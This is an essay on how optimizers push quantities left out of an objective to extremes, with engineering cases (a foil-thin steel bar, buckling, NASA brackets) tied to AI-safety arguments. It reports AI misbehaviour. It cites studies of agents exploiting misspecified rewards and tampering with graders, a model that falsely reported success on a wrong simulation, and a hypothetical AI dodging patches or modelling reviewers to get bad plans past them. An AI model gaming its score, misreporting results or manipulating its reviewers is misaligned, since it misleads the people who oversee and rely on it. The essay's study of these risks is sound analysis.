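Suppose a steel bar one meter long sticks out from a wall and has to hold 1,000 newtons at its free end, roughly the weight of a 100 kg person. The tip may sag by at most 5 mm, the stress may not exceed 250 MPa, and the bar should be as light as possible. Its cross-section is a rectangle, and the search chooses the depth $d$ from top to bottom and the thickness $t$ from side to side. Standard beam theory gives the sag $\delta$, the highest stress $\sigma$ and the mass $m$:

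$$\delta = \frac{4FL^3}{E\,t\,d^3}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{6FL}{t\,d^2}, \qquad m = \rho L\,t\,d$$

Here $F$ is the load, $L$ the length, $E$ the stiffness of steel (200 GPa) and $\rho$ its density (7,850 kg/m³). Putting in the two limits and solving for the thickness in meters gives

$$t \ge \frac{4 \times 10^{-6}}{d^3} \;\;\text{(sag)}, \qquad t \ge \frac{2.4 \times 10^{-5}}{d^2} \;\;\text{(stress)}$$

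The bar has to satisfy both limits, so the larger thickness applies. The sag limit sets the thickness up to a depth of 167 mm, and the stress limit sets it beyond that.

| Depth | Thickness | Mass | Load that buckles it sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mm | 4 mm | 3.1 kg | 530 N |
| 200 mm | 0.6 mm | 0.94 kg | 3.6 N |
| 400 mm | 0.15 mm | 0.47 kg | 0.11 N |

A bar's stiffness grows with the cube of its depth and its strength with the square, but its mass grows only in proportion to depth. A deeper, thinner bar can therefore always meet the same limits on sag and stress with less mass. Once the stress limit determines the thickness, every doubling of the depth halves the mass, so there is no lightest bar. At a depth of one meter, where beam theory no longer really applies, the formulas give a steel thickness of 0.024 mm, about that of heavy kitchen foil.

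All three bars in the table meet both written limits according to the formulas, and all three would twist sideways and collapse before they carried the load. The last column uses a formula that Virgin and Harvey, in *A lateral-torsional buckling demonstration model using 3D printing*, give for a bar loaded at its tip:

$$F_{\text{cr}} = \frac{4.013}{L^2}\sqrt{E I_y\, G J} \;\approx\; 0.67\,\sqrt{EG}\;\frac{d\,t^3}{L^2}$$

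$EI_y$ is the bar's resistance to sideways bending, $GJ$ is its resistance to twisting, and $G$ is the shear stiffness of steel, about 77 GPa. The second form holds for a rectangular cross-section. Virgin and Harvey printed a small plastic bar, hung weights from it, and estimated a buckling load of 0.49 N, compared with 0.42 N from the formula.

In this formula, the thickness is cubed. Under the stress limit, each doubling of the depth cuts the required thickness to a quarter, which halves the mass but divides the buckling load by 32.

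Adding one constraint stops this. If the bar must not buckle below 1,000 N, its thickness has to be at least $0.0023/d^{1/3}$ meters, and mass under this limit rises with depth instead of falling. Under the sag limit, a deeper bar is still lighter. The search stops where the two limits meet, at a bar 92 mm deep and 5.1 mm thick that weighs 3.7 kg. This bar has no margin above the 1,000 N buckling requirement. Raising the requirement to 2,000 N would give a bar 85 mm deep and 6.6 mm thick that weighs about 4.4 kg.

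Other constraints keep the optimizer from thinning the bar to foil but don't make it safe. With a maximum depth of 100 mm, the optimizer returns the first bar in the table. With a minimum thickness of 3 mm, it returns a bar 110 mm deep that weighs 2.6 kg and buckles at about 250 N, a quarter of its load.

By the test used for the other cases, the foil bar is partly a result of simulator error, because the sag formula assumes that the bar stays flat. If a builder braced the bar sideways along its whole length, the formulas would be accurate again, but the search would still produce foil. That foil would dent at a touch and quickly rust through, and these failures would come purely from omitting requirements for dent and rust resistance.

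### When does an unmentioned quantity go to an extreme?

The bar lost its sideways strength because that saved weight. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described the general problem in a 2014 online discussion of AI risk. He wrote that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimizer "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that the result may be very bad if people care about one of those variables.

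Optimizers often push unconstrained variables to extremes, but not always. Thickness went to an extreme because thinner steel allowed a lighter bar at a greater depth. The bar's color is also unconstrained, but the optimizer doesn't push it to an extreme because no color makes the bar lighter.

*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, an essay on Russell's remark, says that the remark is not obviously true in general. It is likely to hold when the search drives its target to an unusual value, but perhaps not when the target only has to be plausible. The bar fits this pattern, since the foil appears when the engineer asks for the lightest bar. If the engineer had asked for any bar under 4 kg that met the limits, many sensible ones would have qualified, including the 92 by 5.1 mm one.

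*AGI is likely to be cautious* argues that extreme values are likely only if the environment is perfectly known. This is partly right. If the search scored each bar under small random sideways pushes, foil would score badly and the search would keep some thickness. But uncertainty protects only requirements that affect the score. For example, the random errors in NASA's antenna scores did not steer the search away from branching designs that were hard to build.

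### A theorem about incomplete objectives

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) formalizes the idea. A person cares about $L$ attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the machine's objective includes only $J$ of them, with $J < L$. The condition $C(s) \le 0$ on the state $s$ represents limited resources. $C$ increases with every attribute, so more of one leaves less room for the others. Each attribute also has a floor $b_k$ below which it cannot fall.

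"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves in its first theorem that if the machine's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the objective is at its minimum possible value in that state. Suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum. The machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes. That would increase the score, so the state could not have been final.

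One of their examples is a website that ranks content. The owner cares equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose each value starts at 5, for a total of 20, and none can fall below zero. If the objective includes only the first two, the optimum raises each of them to 7.07 and reduces the other two to zero. The objective rises from 10 to 14.1, while the total the owner cares about falls from 20 to 14.1.

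That loss is limited because the attributes cannot go below zero. The second theorem concerns worse cases and assumes that any sufficiently large change to the world, in any direction, is either impossible or undesirable. For any level of value, however low, complete optimization will end below it if the lower bound of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. This holds for every search algorithm and every choice of omitted attributes.

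These assumptions do not always hold in engineering. Searches are rarely complete, and a coarse grid in topology optimization can preserve some thickness by accident. The possible loss is also usually limited, because a design has no physical effect until someone builds it, and an engineer who sees a bar as thin as foil can reject it after wasting only an afternoon. The loss could be far greater if nobody can see the fault, such as a crack inside a part that no scanner can check.

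The assumption that all requirements compete for the same resources is probably the one that fails most often. Some requirements can be met without making the objective worse. For example, the evolved antenna element for NASA's relay satellite happened to perform the functions of two separate types of element. A design can meet a requirement of this kind by luck, even when the requirement was omitted.

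An omitted requirement can also be violated for little or no benefit. In the machining study by Mirzendehdel and colleagues, the support bracket lost almost no stiffness when the program enforced tool access, but without that rule the score did not depend on whether a shop could make the bracket. The theorem does not cover such cases, which suggest a second, milder problem in which requirements that don't compete with the objective are left to chance rather than pushed to an extreme.

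Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two remedies work in their model. In the first, the machine holds every unmentioned attribute constant. Any gain in its objective is then a real gain, provided the objective values the mentioned attributes correctly, but the machine must avoid affecting things that nobody has listed. In the second, a person checks the state at regular intervals and revises the objective to include the attributes that matter most at that point. This works only if the machine doesn't waste resources and changes things slowly compared with how often the person checks. NASA's antenna engineers did something similar between their two runs.

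### Buckling modes that coincide

Structural engineers J. M. T. Thompson and Giles Hunt described a related danger in their 1974 paper "Dangers of Structural Optimization". They warned that an optimizer tends to make several kinds of buckling occur at the same load, which can make a structure extremely sensitive to small imperfections.

A hollow column with thin walls can buckle by bowing as a whole, or its walls can ripple locally. With a fixed amount of metal, a wider column has thinner walls, so it resists bowing better but rippling worse. An optimizer widens the column until both happen at the same load, because that width maximizes the lower of the two loads. But a real column is never quite straight. A slight bow puts extra compression on one wall, which ripples early and loses stiffness, so the column bows further and fails below the calculated load.

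A formula shows how much a small flaw can matter. Ferrari and Sigmund (2025), in *Optimization of the initial post-buckling response of trusses and frames*, describe the load a structure can carry near its buckling point by a series expansion. For a structure that loses strength when it buckles in one particular direction, the first terms of that expansion lead to

$$\frac{\lambda_c}{\lambda_1} \approx 1 - 2\sqrt{|\alpha|\,\Delta}$$

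Here $\lambda_1$ is the buckling load of the perfect structure, $\lambda_c$ is that of the real one, $\Delta$ is the size of an imperfection in the harmful direction, and $\alpha$ is the slope of the load immediately after buckling. For a simple L-shaped frame, $\alpha$ is 0.38, so an imperfection of 0.001 reduces the buckling load by about 4%, and one of 0.01 reduces it by about 12%. The loss is proportional to the square root of $\Delta$, so building the frame ten times more precisely only cuts the loss to about a third. Sensitivity can be greater when several buckling modes interact.

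In *Experiments on interactive buckling in optimized stiffened panels*, Butler, Lillico, Hunt and colleagues compressed five aluminum panels until they collapsed. The panels had been designed with an optimization program that used a simple linear theory of buckling. In all five, the final failure involved significant interaction between buckling modes.

The test conditions here are narrow because the optimizer calculates the strength of only one perfect copy of the design. Unlike in the foil bar case, the engineers had asked for strength. The optimized design lacks tolerance of small errors because adding it would have made the perfect copy somewhat weaker.

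Despite this danger, optimized structures are not always worse. Ferrari and Sigmund cite studies in which structures designed with a limit on buckling carried larger loads in more realistic simulations, though they add that this is not a rule, especially when imperfections are considered.

The obvious response is to include imperfections in the score. Liu, Xiao and Cirak (2025) did this for a shallow dome made of straight struts in *Bayesian buckling load optimisation for structures with geometric uncertainties*. Their program applied small random shape errors to each candidate design and calculated the average and scatter of the resulting buckling loads. It then maximized a weighted score that rewarded a high average and penalized scatter. The resulting dome had 51% less scatter than the dome with the best average, but its average buckling load was 35% lower.

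The second dome may not be safer. If both domes fall the same number of standard deviations below their own averages, the second is stronger only once the first has lost about 70% of its average strength. Unless imperfections can weaken the first dome that much, it is better even when both are badly flawed, despite its greater scatter. Penalizing scatter too heavily can therefore produce a dome that is consistently weak. Requiring that, say, 99% of copies carry a specified load would avoid this.

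### Do patches work?

Two AI safety articles argue that the natural response to a useless design, forbidding it and running the search again, tends to fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Edge instantiation* (last edited in 2016) that for most objectives people might write down, the highest-scoring solution lies at a weird extreme. He predicts that simple patches will move the solution to another extreme instead of to the ordinary one people had in mind.

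In one hypothetical example, an AI is told to fill a cauldron and its score rises with the amount of water, so it floods the building. When its owners forbid it to move more than 50 kg of material, it builds other machines that move the water. If they instead give the full score for any cauldron holding at least four buckets of water, the AI keeps adding water to raise the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99%.

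*Nearest unblocked strategy* predicts that if a penalty excludes the best design, the next best will probably be a very similar one that just escapes the penalty. The article limits this prediction to cases where there are too many options for anyone to list everything similar to the forbidden design, and where the machine lacks a complete definition of what people want. In tic-tac-toe, a programmer who forbids the center square can check that no other square is almost the same. Chess is far too large to check this way, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so nobody has to keep patching the way it evaluates positions.

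The engineering cases give a mixed verdict:

| Search | Fix | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Lightest plate | A lower bound on thickness | No more negative weight |
| Virtual creatures that scored by falling over | Time to collapse before scoring | Falling no longer paid |
| ST5 antenna | One arm, no forks, a term for smoothness | An antenna that flew |
| Lightest bar | A limit on buckling | A usable bar with no margin |
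| Lightest bar | A minimum thickness of 3 mm | A bar that buckles at a quarter of its load |
| Carbon atoms placed at one point | A corrected force formula | A different violation of physics |
| Wing section with one bump | A second test point | A second bump |
| Printed part with overhangs | A limit on slope | Triangles that start in midair |

The two fixes for the bar suggest one reason for the difference. The minimum thickness describes what looked wrong with the foil, while the buckling limit describes what people needed from the bar, so no rectangular bar that satisfies it can buckle under the expected load. Similarly, the slope limit for overhangs describes what printable surfaces usually look like, but the filter that checks for supporting material comes closer to what printing requires.

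Adding a constraint for the real requirement may not fully enforce it. In *Difficulties in truss topology optimization*, a truss had to be stable as well as strong, and the optimal design braced a compressed vertical member with a very thin horizontal one. In a perfect truss, the brace carries no force until the vertical member buckles, so the limits on stress and buckling did not affect it. The remedy was to assume that the truss was slightly crooked from the start, so that the brace carried some force.

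Ferrari and Sigmund describe a longer chain. Maximizing stiffness tends to produce slender members that buckle together. A buckling constraint raises the load at which this happens, but doesn't reliably control the structure's sensitivity to imperfections. Limiting the slope $\alpha$ removes the sudden loss of strength in one direction, but a structure with zero slope can still lose strength in both directions. They therefore also require the load to curve upward after buckling. In their simple truss and frame examples, constraining the slope and curvature reduced the sensitivity to imperfections. The sequence looks like the one Yudkowsky predicts, except that each step brought the engineers closer to a usable structure.

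A tournament for a space-combat board game offers a cruder test. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat won the 1981 American national championship with a strange-looking fleet he had designed using his program Eurisko, according to an account reprinted by HG Starships in *Professor Lenat and EURISKO’s Winning Fleet*. The organizers changed the rules for 1982, and Lenat used Eurisko again and won with a very different fleet. Lenat credited himself with 60% of the win and the program with 40%, according to *Replicating Douglas Lenat’s Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, so this is weak evidence about what a search does on its own.

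This evidence cannot settle Yudkowsky's claim, which concerns AI systems far more capable than these optimizers. He says that the problem is much less severe for less advanced systems and that patches which work early may stop working later, so a successful patch on a bar or an antenna is compatible with his view. The engineering record is evidence against the broader claim that patches always fail, but it cannot show that they would keep working against a search with many more options.

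### Does a stronger search make it worse?

The bar example suggests that allowing a wider range of designs can make the violation worse. A search limited to depths of 100 mm returns a bar that buckles at about half its load, and a search that can reach 400 mm returns one that buckles under the weight of a few paper clips. Drela's wing sections also performed worse away from the test point as he gave the program more freedom to shape them. In both cases the range of available designs grew, which is not quite the same as searching a fixed range more thoroughly.

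Some direct evidence comes from learning systems. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) quotes a study by Pan and colleagues, who found that more capable AI agents often exploit badly specified rewards, "achieving higher proxy reward and lower true reward" than less capable ones. The proxy reward is the score the designers wrote down, and the true reward is what they wanted.

No engineering experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have run weaker and stronger searches on the same incomplete objective and measured how each affects the omitted requirements. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) discusses limiting optimization power as a possible remedy for bad objectives, but the studies it cites on this date from 2016 to 2023. Such an experiment would not be hard to design. Engineers could track a quantity that the objective leaves out, such as the crimping force of the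 redesigned stent, while giving the search more runs or a better model.

The damage does not necessarily keep growing as the search becomes more powerful. Once the objective for the steel bar includes the buckling limit, the best rectangular bar is 92 mm deep and 5.1 mm thick, and a search a thousand times more powerful would return the same bar.

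## Can engineers state the missing requirements before the search begins?

The steel bar was usable because somebody knew to specify a buckling limit. NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center has tried to specify such limits in advance for the metal brackets and frames that hold scientific instruments. Its process, called Evolved Structures, uses generative design, commercial software built on topology optimization that returns several finished designs for one set of requirements. Engineers can state most of what they need from these parts before the search begins, but people still find faults in the results, and some of those faults have led to new rules.

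### What the engineers write down

In *Evolved Structures Guide for GSFC Applications*, Goddard engineer Ryan McClelland tells users to first document all known requirements and their sources. Users then enter many of these requirements as solid shapes. A *preserve* is metal that must be in the finished part, such as the ring around a bolt hole. An *obstacle* is space that the part must leave empty.

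| Requirement | Example from the guide | Where the need comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Launch loads | About 32 times gravity for 18 kg of hardware | Physics |
| Vibration | Lowest natural frequency above 100 Hz for small components | Mostly physics |
| Light paths | An obstacle along each beam in an optical instrument | Physics |
| Heat | A preserve thick enough to conduct the required heat | Physics |
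| Bolt holes | Metal three bolt diameters across at each hole | Physics and assembly |
| Astronauts | The force of a kick | Physics and people |
| Tools | Clear space at least twice as deep as the bolt is long, and a tool angle of at most 15 degrees | People |
| Glued joints | Room to inject the glue, clean up and inspect | People |
| Milling | A cutter at least 0.125 inches wide | The workshop |

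Even the vibration limits, which keep parts from resonating with the launch vehicle, are partly there to save work. Above 50 Hz, for example, some components no longer need a separate vibration survey.

These rules can be very specific. For example, the obstacle above a bolt is 0.14 inches wider than the washer, to leave room for a cutter 0.125 inches across and an error of 0.014 inches in the position of the hole. The stress calculation uses neither number, so it would not lead the search to leave that room. If the engineer forgets to put an obstacle in the hole itself, the software will probably fill the hole with metal.

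### One bracket, from requirements to test

McClelland's *Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing* follows one bracket through the process. The bracket is for EXCITE, a balloon mission that studies planets around other stars, and it holds a 1.35 kg assembly that redirects light from the telescope. It had to fit four bolts on the assembly and three on the telescope, stay clear of the assembly and its light, and weigh about 0.2 kg. It also had to survive the jolt of the parachute, at 10 times gravity vertically and 3 times sideways. Its lowest natural frequency had to be above 100 Hz so that the instrument's cooler would not set it vibrating.

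None of these requirements covers how the part will be bolted in place or manufactured. The engineer added those needs in the set-up, using cylindrical obstacles to reserve room for the bolts and a setting to limit the search to shapes a milling machine or metal printer could make.

A designer and a structural analyst worked on the same bracket for two days and produced four versions. The first was too heavy. They cut pockets into the second and adjusted the pockets in the third to stiffen it. The fourth met the requirements, but neither milling nor printing could readily produce it. With the software, one engineer entered the requirements in about 30 minutes, and the computer took about an hour to return one design for milling and another for printing.

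McClelland compares the designs by dividing the lowest natural frequency by the mass. A 0.2 kg bracket needs at least 500 Hz per kilogram to reach 100 Hz. The third human version had 240 Hz per kilogram, the milled design 740 and the printed design 885. The highest stress was about a seventh as large in the milled design as in the human design, and about a ninth as large in the printed design.

In vibration tests of three brackets, the lowest frequencies were within 3% of the predictions. The brackets also carried more load than predicted, generally over 200% more, probably because the prediction relied on the stress at the worst point. The milled bracket was stronger than the printed ones, although the simulation had predicted the opposite. McClelland suggests that the strength data for the printed metals were less accurate.

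These results are good, but they cover one bracket and two human engineers, and the comparison comes from the developer of the process. McClelland reports similar gains on 20 other parts, including an optical bench that replaced seven pieces, but doesn't give figures for each part.

### What people still have to check

The search models a part as coarse blocks, which miss local peaks in stress, so an engineer has to repeat the analysis in more detail. Specialists analyze flight parts more extensively. Manufacturers offer automatic checks of whether they can make a part, but for printed parts and complex milled ones, McClelland wants comments from the person who will prepare the job and answer for the result. The guide recommends using a cheap plastic print or virtual reality to check whether all the components will fit into an assembly.

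Some of the judgment is visual. McClelland has said that the algorithm can make structures too thin. The software has a minimum thickness for printed parts, but a strut can exceed the minimum and still be too thin for its position in the structure. Engineers also choose the target mass partly by eye. They might start at 20% of the mass that the part supports and adjust the target until the design "looks good".

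Several entries in the guide appear to come from problems with earlier parts:

- One part had four separate bolt areas close together. It was stiffer for its mass than a version with the areas joined, but the bolt areas bent away during machining. The guide now suggests joining bolt areas that are close together, at the cost of some extra metal.
- When one component is more than ten times heavier than another, the search sometimes leaves the lighter one's mount unattached. The engineer can exaggerate the smaller load or connect the mount by hand.
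- During testing, teams sometimes need somewhere to attach a cable, a thermal blanket or a light baffle that nobody had planned. The guide recommends adding spare threaded holes.

The spare holes are unusual because they provide for requirements that nobody has identified yet.

### Five ways to supply a requirement

| Method | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Checklists and standards | Needs that earlier parts revealed | Needs peculiar to a new kind of part |
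| Restricting the design space | Whole families of unusable designs | Bad designs inside the limits, and good ones outside |
| Review between runs | Faults that a reviewer can recognize in a result | Hidden or rare faults, and those that have not appeared yet |
| Asking for several designs | Preferences that are hard to express as a number | Any fault that all the designs share |
| Interactive selection | Judgments that a person can make only by looking | Anything invisible, and searches too large to watch |

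Restricting the design space both helped and hurt the ST5 antennas. The ban on forks made them easier to build, but the earlier four-arm rule had given every design the same dead spot, so asking for several designs would not have avoided it.

Goddard's engineers can run the search for several materials, target masses and manufacturing methods at once. In one example, two designs weighed 68 g each, but one was stiffer and the other looked easier to make. An engineer can choose between them without deciding in advance how much stiffness to give up for simpler machining.

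In interactive selection, a person picks the better designs while the search is running. Adjusting the target mass at Goddard was a slow version of this. Interactive selection would be impractical for a search like Thompson's, because nobody could judge 250,000 circuits by eye, and a circuit diagram doesn't show how the circuit behaves in the cold.

A solar-energy project shows how review between runs can help. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite a program that arranges solar panels in three dimensions. They scored each version by the energy its panels would collect in Boston on one June day. The first search found designs about four times as efficient as a flat panel, but some of the panels hung in midair.

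The team classes the floating panels as a violation of physics. They fit the definition of an omitted requirement better, because the problem was that the score did not require panels to have support, not that sunlight was miscalculated. A coding agent noticed the floating panels and proposed a check that starts at the ground and follows shared corners from panel to panel. The score then penalized any design with panels that this check could not reach.

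The next search produced overlapping panels and slivers less than a millimeter wide. This was a simulator error, because the light simulation missed some of the shadows. After another repair, the search found a table-shaped structure that used 40% less panel area than an earlier human design, an open cube, and collected 89% as much energy. With the same area as the cube, the best design collected 2.9% more energy.

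The repairs fixed only the faults that had appeared. The support check accepted a panel that touched its neighbor at a single corner, even if that corner could not survive a storm. The score still covered only one summer day, a simplification Brenner and colleagues adopted for illustration. One of their later designs has panels tilted at 19 degrees, which matches the noon sun on that day.

### Finding out which gaps matter

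Engineers can also ask the person who commissioned the part. Asking about everything is tedious, and some answers hardly change the design. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Consequence-guided clarification*, use topology optimization to decide which questions are worth asking. They list the possible interpretations of an incomplete specification and optimize a design for each. They then calculate how much worse a design $d$ would be if interpretation $t$ were the right one:

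$$\ell(d,t) = \frac{C_t(d)}{V_t} - 1$$

$C_t(d)$ is the compliance of design $d$ under interpretation $t$, and $V_t$ is the lowest compliance found under that interpretation. If the loss is at most 5% under every remaining interpretation, the program accepts the design without further questions.

Comparing the best scores is not enough to show whether an unknown matters. Suppose an engineer divides a fixed amount of material between two springs, and a spring with a share $x$ has stiffness $x^3$. The forces on them are $\theta^2$ and $(1-\theta)^2$, but the engineer doesn't know $\theta$. The best possible compliance is 1 for every $\theta$, but the split that achieves it depends on $\theta$. An even split, which is best for $\theta = 0.5$, has a compliance of 3.29 if $\theta$ turns out to be 0.2.

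In one structural task, the source omitted both the height and the width of the load. Without either value, the best of the first four designs could have had almost eight times the necessary compliance. Once the program had the height, the possible loss fell to less than 0.1%, whatever the width.

Yang and Wang tested the method on 36 incompletely described problems from research papers. In 26 of them, the design for the most obvious interpretation failed under at least one other. They simulated correct answers for each of 134 interpretations in turn. Asking about every detail took 188 questions, compared with 105 for their method, not counting a few basic questions that they always asked. Most of the saving came from the 5% test, since applying it only to the default design took 117 questions.

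The method works for known gaps, such as a load with no stated position. It cannot generate questions about an interpretation that nobody listed. The tests did not cover manufacturing requirements.

### Language models as designers

A language model might fill some of these gaps without asking, because it has learned from human text what people usually need. In a small test of this from the stent project, Starostina and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the simulation results for the original stent and asked for one improved design. The model widened the narrow tips of the bends, which reduced strain by 7.5%. When they replaced the physical descriptions with neutral names but kept the numbers, the model moved a link away from one of the simulation's artificial supports. Strain did not improve, and the stent shortened 66% more.

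Each version was tried only once, but the difference suggests that knowing what the part was helped. It did not prevent every bad idea, because two of the three answers from versions that identified the part as a stent also made it longer, which reduces its shortening only as a percentage of its length.

*Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (Zou, Shen and colleagues, 2026) concludes that GPT-6 Astra does not reliably meet requirements that the text only implies. The study gave it 12 written descriptions, six of shapes and six of functions, and asked for a computer-aided design (CAD) model of each. All 12 designs met every listed requirement, and 11 passed checks for valid solid geometry. But typical errors included gaps where parts should join, drive components that nothing held in place, and pieces with no function.

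Wilhelm, Zhou and Napp (2026), in *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design*, asked GPT-5.5 to choose components for a small quadcopter and a line-following robot. They checked 30 designs against detailed models of what each robot needed; 23 broke at least one rule, and the component catalogs lacked the data to judge the other seven. The language model did better at helping to write the rules, which a designer then corrected before a conventional optimizer chose the components.

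Requirements can also get lost during simulation setup. Starostina and colleagues asked six language models to set up a study of a simple bar from a plain description. Five succeeded in 10 of 11 sessions, but the weakest, Qwen 3.5, succeeded in only one of nine. In three of its failures, it accepted a simulation that measured the wrong thing, such as one of a bar with no pulling force, and reported success.

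The solar project shows that a search driven by a language model can exploit a simulator. Ordinary optimizers do this too, sometimes more. In another test, Starostina and colleagues had four language models and Tosca, an industrial shape optimizer, reshape a hole in a plate to reduce the peak stress. They checked the results on a finer grid. The coarse grid had understated the stress in Tosca's best design by 13%, because Tosca had made a step too sharp for the grid to resolve. For the language models' designs, the error was 4% to 10%. But these models had been told about the finer check and could make only smooth changes.

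The models were also told not to solve the plate problem with their own code, and a scan of 746 programs they wrote found no violations. *OWE-Bench* (2026) looked for cheating in 2,912 trials of tasks that involve code repositories rather than physical parts, and found attempts to exploit the grading in 38 of them (1.3%). None of the attempts to tamper with the grader raised a score.

Direct comparisons with engineers are rarer. *CADWorld* (Ma, Li and Li, 2026) tested seven AI agents on long tasks in the design program FreeCAD. The best agent succeeded on 17.5% of them, compared with 87.0% for an expert. The agents' scores partly measure skill with a mouse, since they had to work from screenshots. GPT-6 Astra could edit the stent's design files directly, and it reduced strain by 32%, compared with 10% for Tosca from the same starting design. No human engineer took part in that comparison.

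A design can also score well on a benchmark that leaves some requirements unchecked. *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026) notes that a frame may closely match the desired shape and still have a bolt pattern that is a millimeter off. Newer benchmarks test function too, but *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (2026) states that its checks do not certify a part as ready for manufacture.

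### Do the lists settle down?

Engineers seem able to state the missing requirements in advance for small metal brackets. After more than 20 parts, Goddard's guide has default numbers for bolts, tools, cutters and launch loads, and many of the lessons it records are minor additions. But it does not record how many new requirements each part revealed, so there is only qualitative evidence that new requirements are becoming rarer.

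Wilhelm and colleagues took the best designs under several earlier versions of the line-following robot's requirements and checked them against the final version. Of the designs from the fifth version, 24 of 43 were still acceptable, compared with 22 of 32 from the ninth. The higher share for the ninth may not mean the requirements were getting closer to correct, since later versions would naturally resemble the final one whether or not it was correct.

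An expert had separately written another set of requirements for the same robot. Only 29 of the expert's 69 best designs met the requirements in the final version, and only 7 of the final version's 34 best designs met the expert's. They differed most on battery life, because the expert counted all of a battery's listed energy as usable and the final version counted only part of it. A list of requirements can therefore stop changing and still differ from what another competent engineer would write.

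The first list is likely to have larger gaps when the kind of part is unfamiliar. The solar researchers started with limits on panel area and position but none on support. Any bracket specification would have covered support by including mounting points. Software that borrows requirements from earlier designs may have the same weakness. *ExpConCAD* (2026) uses previous CAD cases to fill in missing spatial constraints, such as how deep a cut must go to pass through a part. That helps when a new part resembles an old one, but a first solar tower has few close precedents.

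Even a familiar part can need a longer list of requirements when its production or use changes. At Goddard, a bracket that is printed instead of milled needs additional tests and inspection. When McClelland described the process, it had produced parts only up to about 0.6 meters long, and the larger trusses planned next may have requirements that engineers did not encounter with the brackets.

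## Do these cases support building AI without models of people?

Goddard's list of requirements grew because engineers looked at finished brackets and noticed what was wrong with them. An AI system with a good model of those engineers might have predicted some of their complaints. But Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *Thoughts on Human Models* that such a model makes the system's work harder for people to check. Although their essay does not discuss antennas or brackets, most of the searches that produced those designs had no human model, so the engineering cases give some idea of what people catch and miss when they check the output of a system without one.

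### The independent audit

Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish between what people want on reflection and the procedures they use to judge it, such as approving a plan that looks good. A human model represents the procedures, for example by predicting whether a person would say yes or no to a described outcome. A system that searches hard for a predicted yes may find an outcome that people would approve of but would not want on reflection.

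Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is a very capable AI that designs the mass transit system for a new city. Its developers first run it on data for an invented city, then for stranger ones. The plans look reasonable and come with metrics and arguments in their favor. The developers must then decide whether to let it plan the real city. Kumar and Garrabrant would trust it more readily if it had no human model. With one, its plans might look good because of what it knew about the developers rather than what it knew about transit.

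Bayes' rule shows the size of the effect. Let $p$ be the share of the system's plans that are good, $g$ the chance that a good plan passes review, and $b$ the chance that a bad one does. Then

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{passes}) = \frac{p\,g}{p\,g + (1-p)\,b}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that half the plans are good and that every good plan passes review. If one bad plan in ten also passes, a plan that passes has a 91% chance of being good. If the system models its reviewers well enough to get eight bad plans in ten past them, the chance falls to 56%. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exams instead of the subject, which raises the student's score but makes it a worse measure of what the student knows.

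Leaving out the human model does not completely remove this problem. If developers keep rejecting flawed plans and changing the system, they will eventually keep a version whose plans pass, possibly for the wrong reasons. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker because it acts less often, and the engineering cases suggest how much less often. Thompson's program scored 250,000 circuits in one run, while NASA's ST5 team revised its antenna requirements once, between two runs. A reviewer's blind spot that could strongly influence a design by affecting all 250,000 scores would have far less influence if it affected only one revision.

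The essay also considers ordinary bugs, such as a programmer reversing the sign of an antenna's objective, which would make the search return a terrible antenna. The same mistake in a powerful system with a detailed model of what people value might lead it to pursue what they most dislike. Knowledge of people would also help a faulty system predict which loopholes its overseers would miss.

Kumar and Garrabrant do not claim that these arguments are conclusive. If a system has no human models, someone still has to turn a useful task into one the system can do without knowing about people, and Kumar and Garrabrant concede that the resulting specification will usually be incomplete.

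### How much does a useful system need to know about people?

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that he did not dispute the essay's reasoning but disagreed with its main point. He measures information about what people want in bits, each of which halves the range of things a system might do. He argues that the most useful systems will be those that obtain the most bits and interpret them correctly, and that a system with that much information understands people well enough to have the problems described in the essay. Shah also doubted that developers could settle for a less useful system with less information, because somebody else would build the more useful kind unless there were strong global coordination or one developer were far ahead of the rest.

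His argument is more convincing for some products than for others. A three-digit number carries about 10 bits, so a bracket specification with 30 such numbers has about 300 bits, plus the shapes the engineer draws. Most of those bits describe loads, bolts and cutters. A transit planner, by contrast, needs to know how far people will walk, what fares they consider fair, and how much noise they will put up with at night.

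*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is the edited transcript of a later conversation in which the two narrowed their disagreement. Shah said the amount of human modeling in a system depends mainly on its task, and he favored steering AI toward physics and engineering over sales and marketing. Garrabrant thought it moderately likely that systems without human models would be significantly easier to align, meaning to make them reliably do what their operators want. He thought the chance that such systems would be enough to "save the world" was small, but large enough to justify research.

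Garrabrant's reasons had also changed since the essay. He now put more weight on whether overseers could look inside a system and tell what it was doing. He thought that with perhaps 20 years of effort they might learn to distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people, but he saw no hope of distinguishing a system that models people for legitimate reasons from one that is trying to manipulate them. Shah was much more optimistic about oversight.

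Shah's main counterargument concerned oversight. People can give a system feedback on its results alone, such as whether a predicted measurement was correct, and this reveals little about them. They can also give feedback on how it reached those results, which could make it much safer. But a system that learns to satisfy people's judgment of its reasoning will probably learn a good deal about people, so strictly avoiding human models could mean giving up a valuable form of oversight. Garrabrant accepted that both approaches had risks. A system that gets no guidance on how to reason has to find a method through a long search, and its overseers may find that method alien. He wanted researchers to work on both approaches, while Shah still thought the one with oversight was far more likely to succeed.

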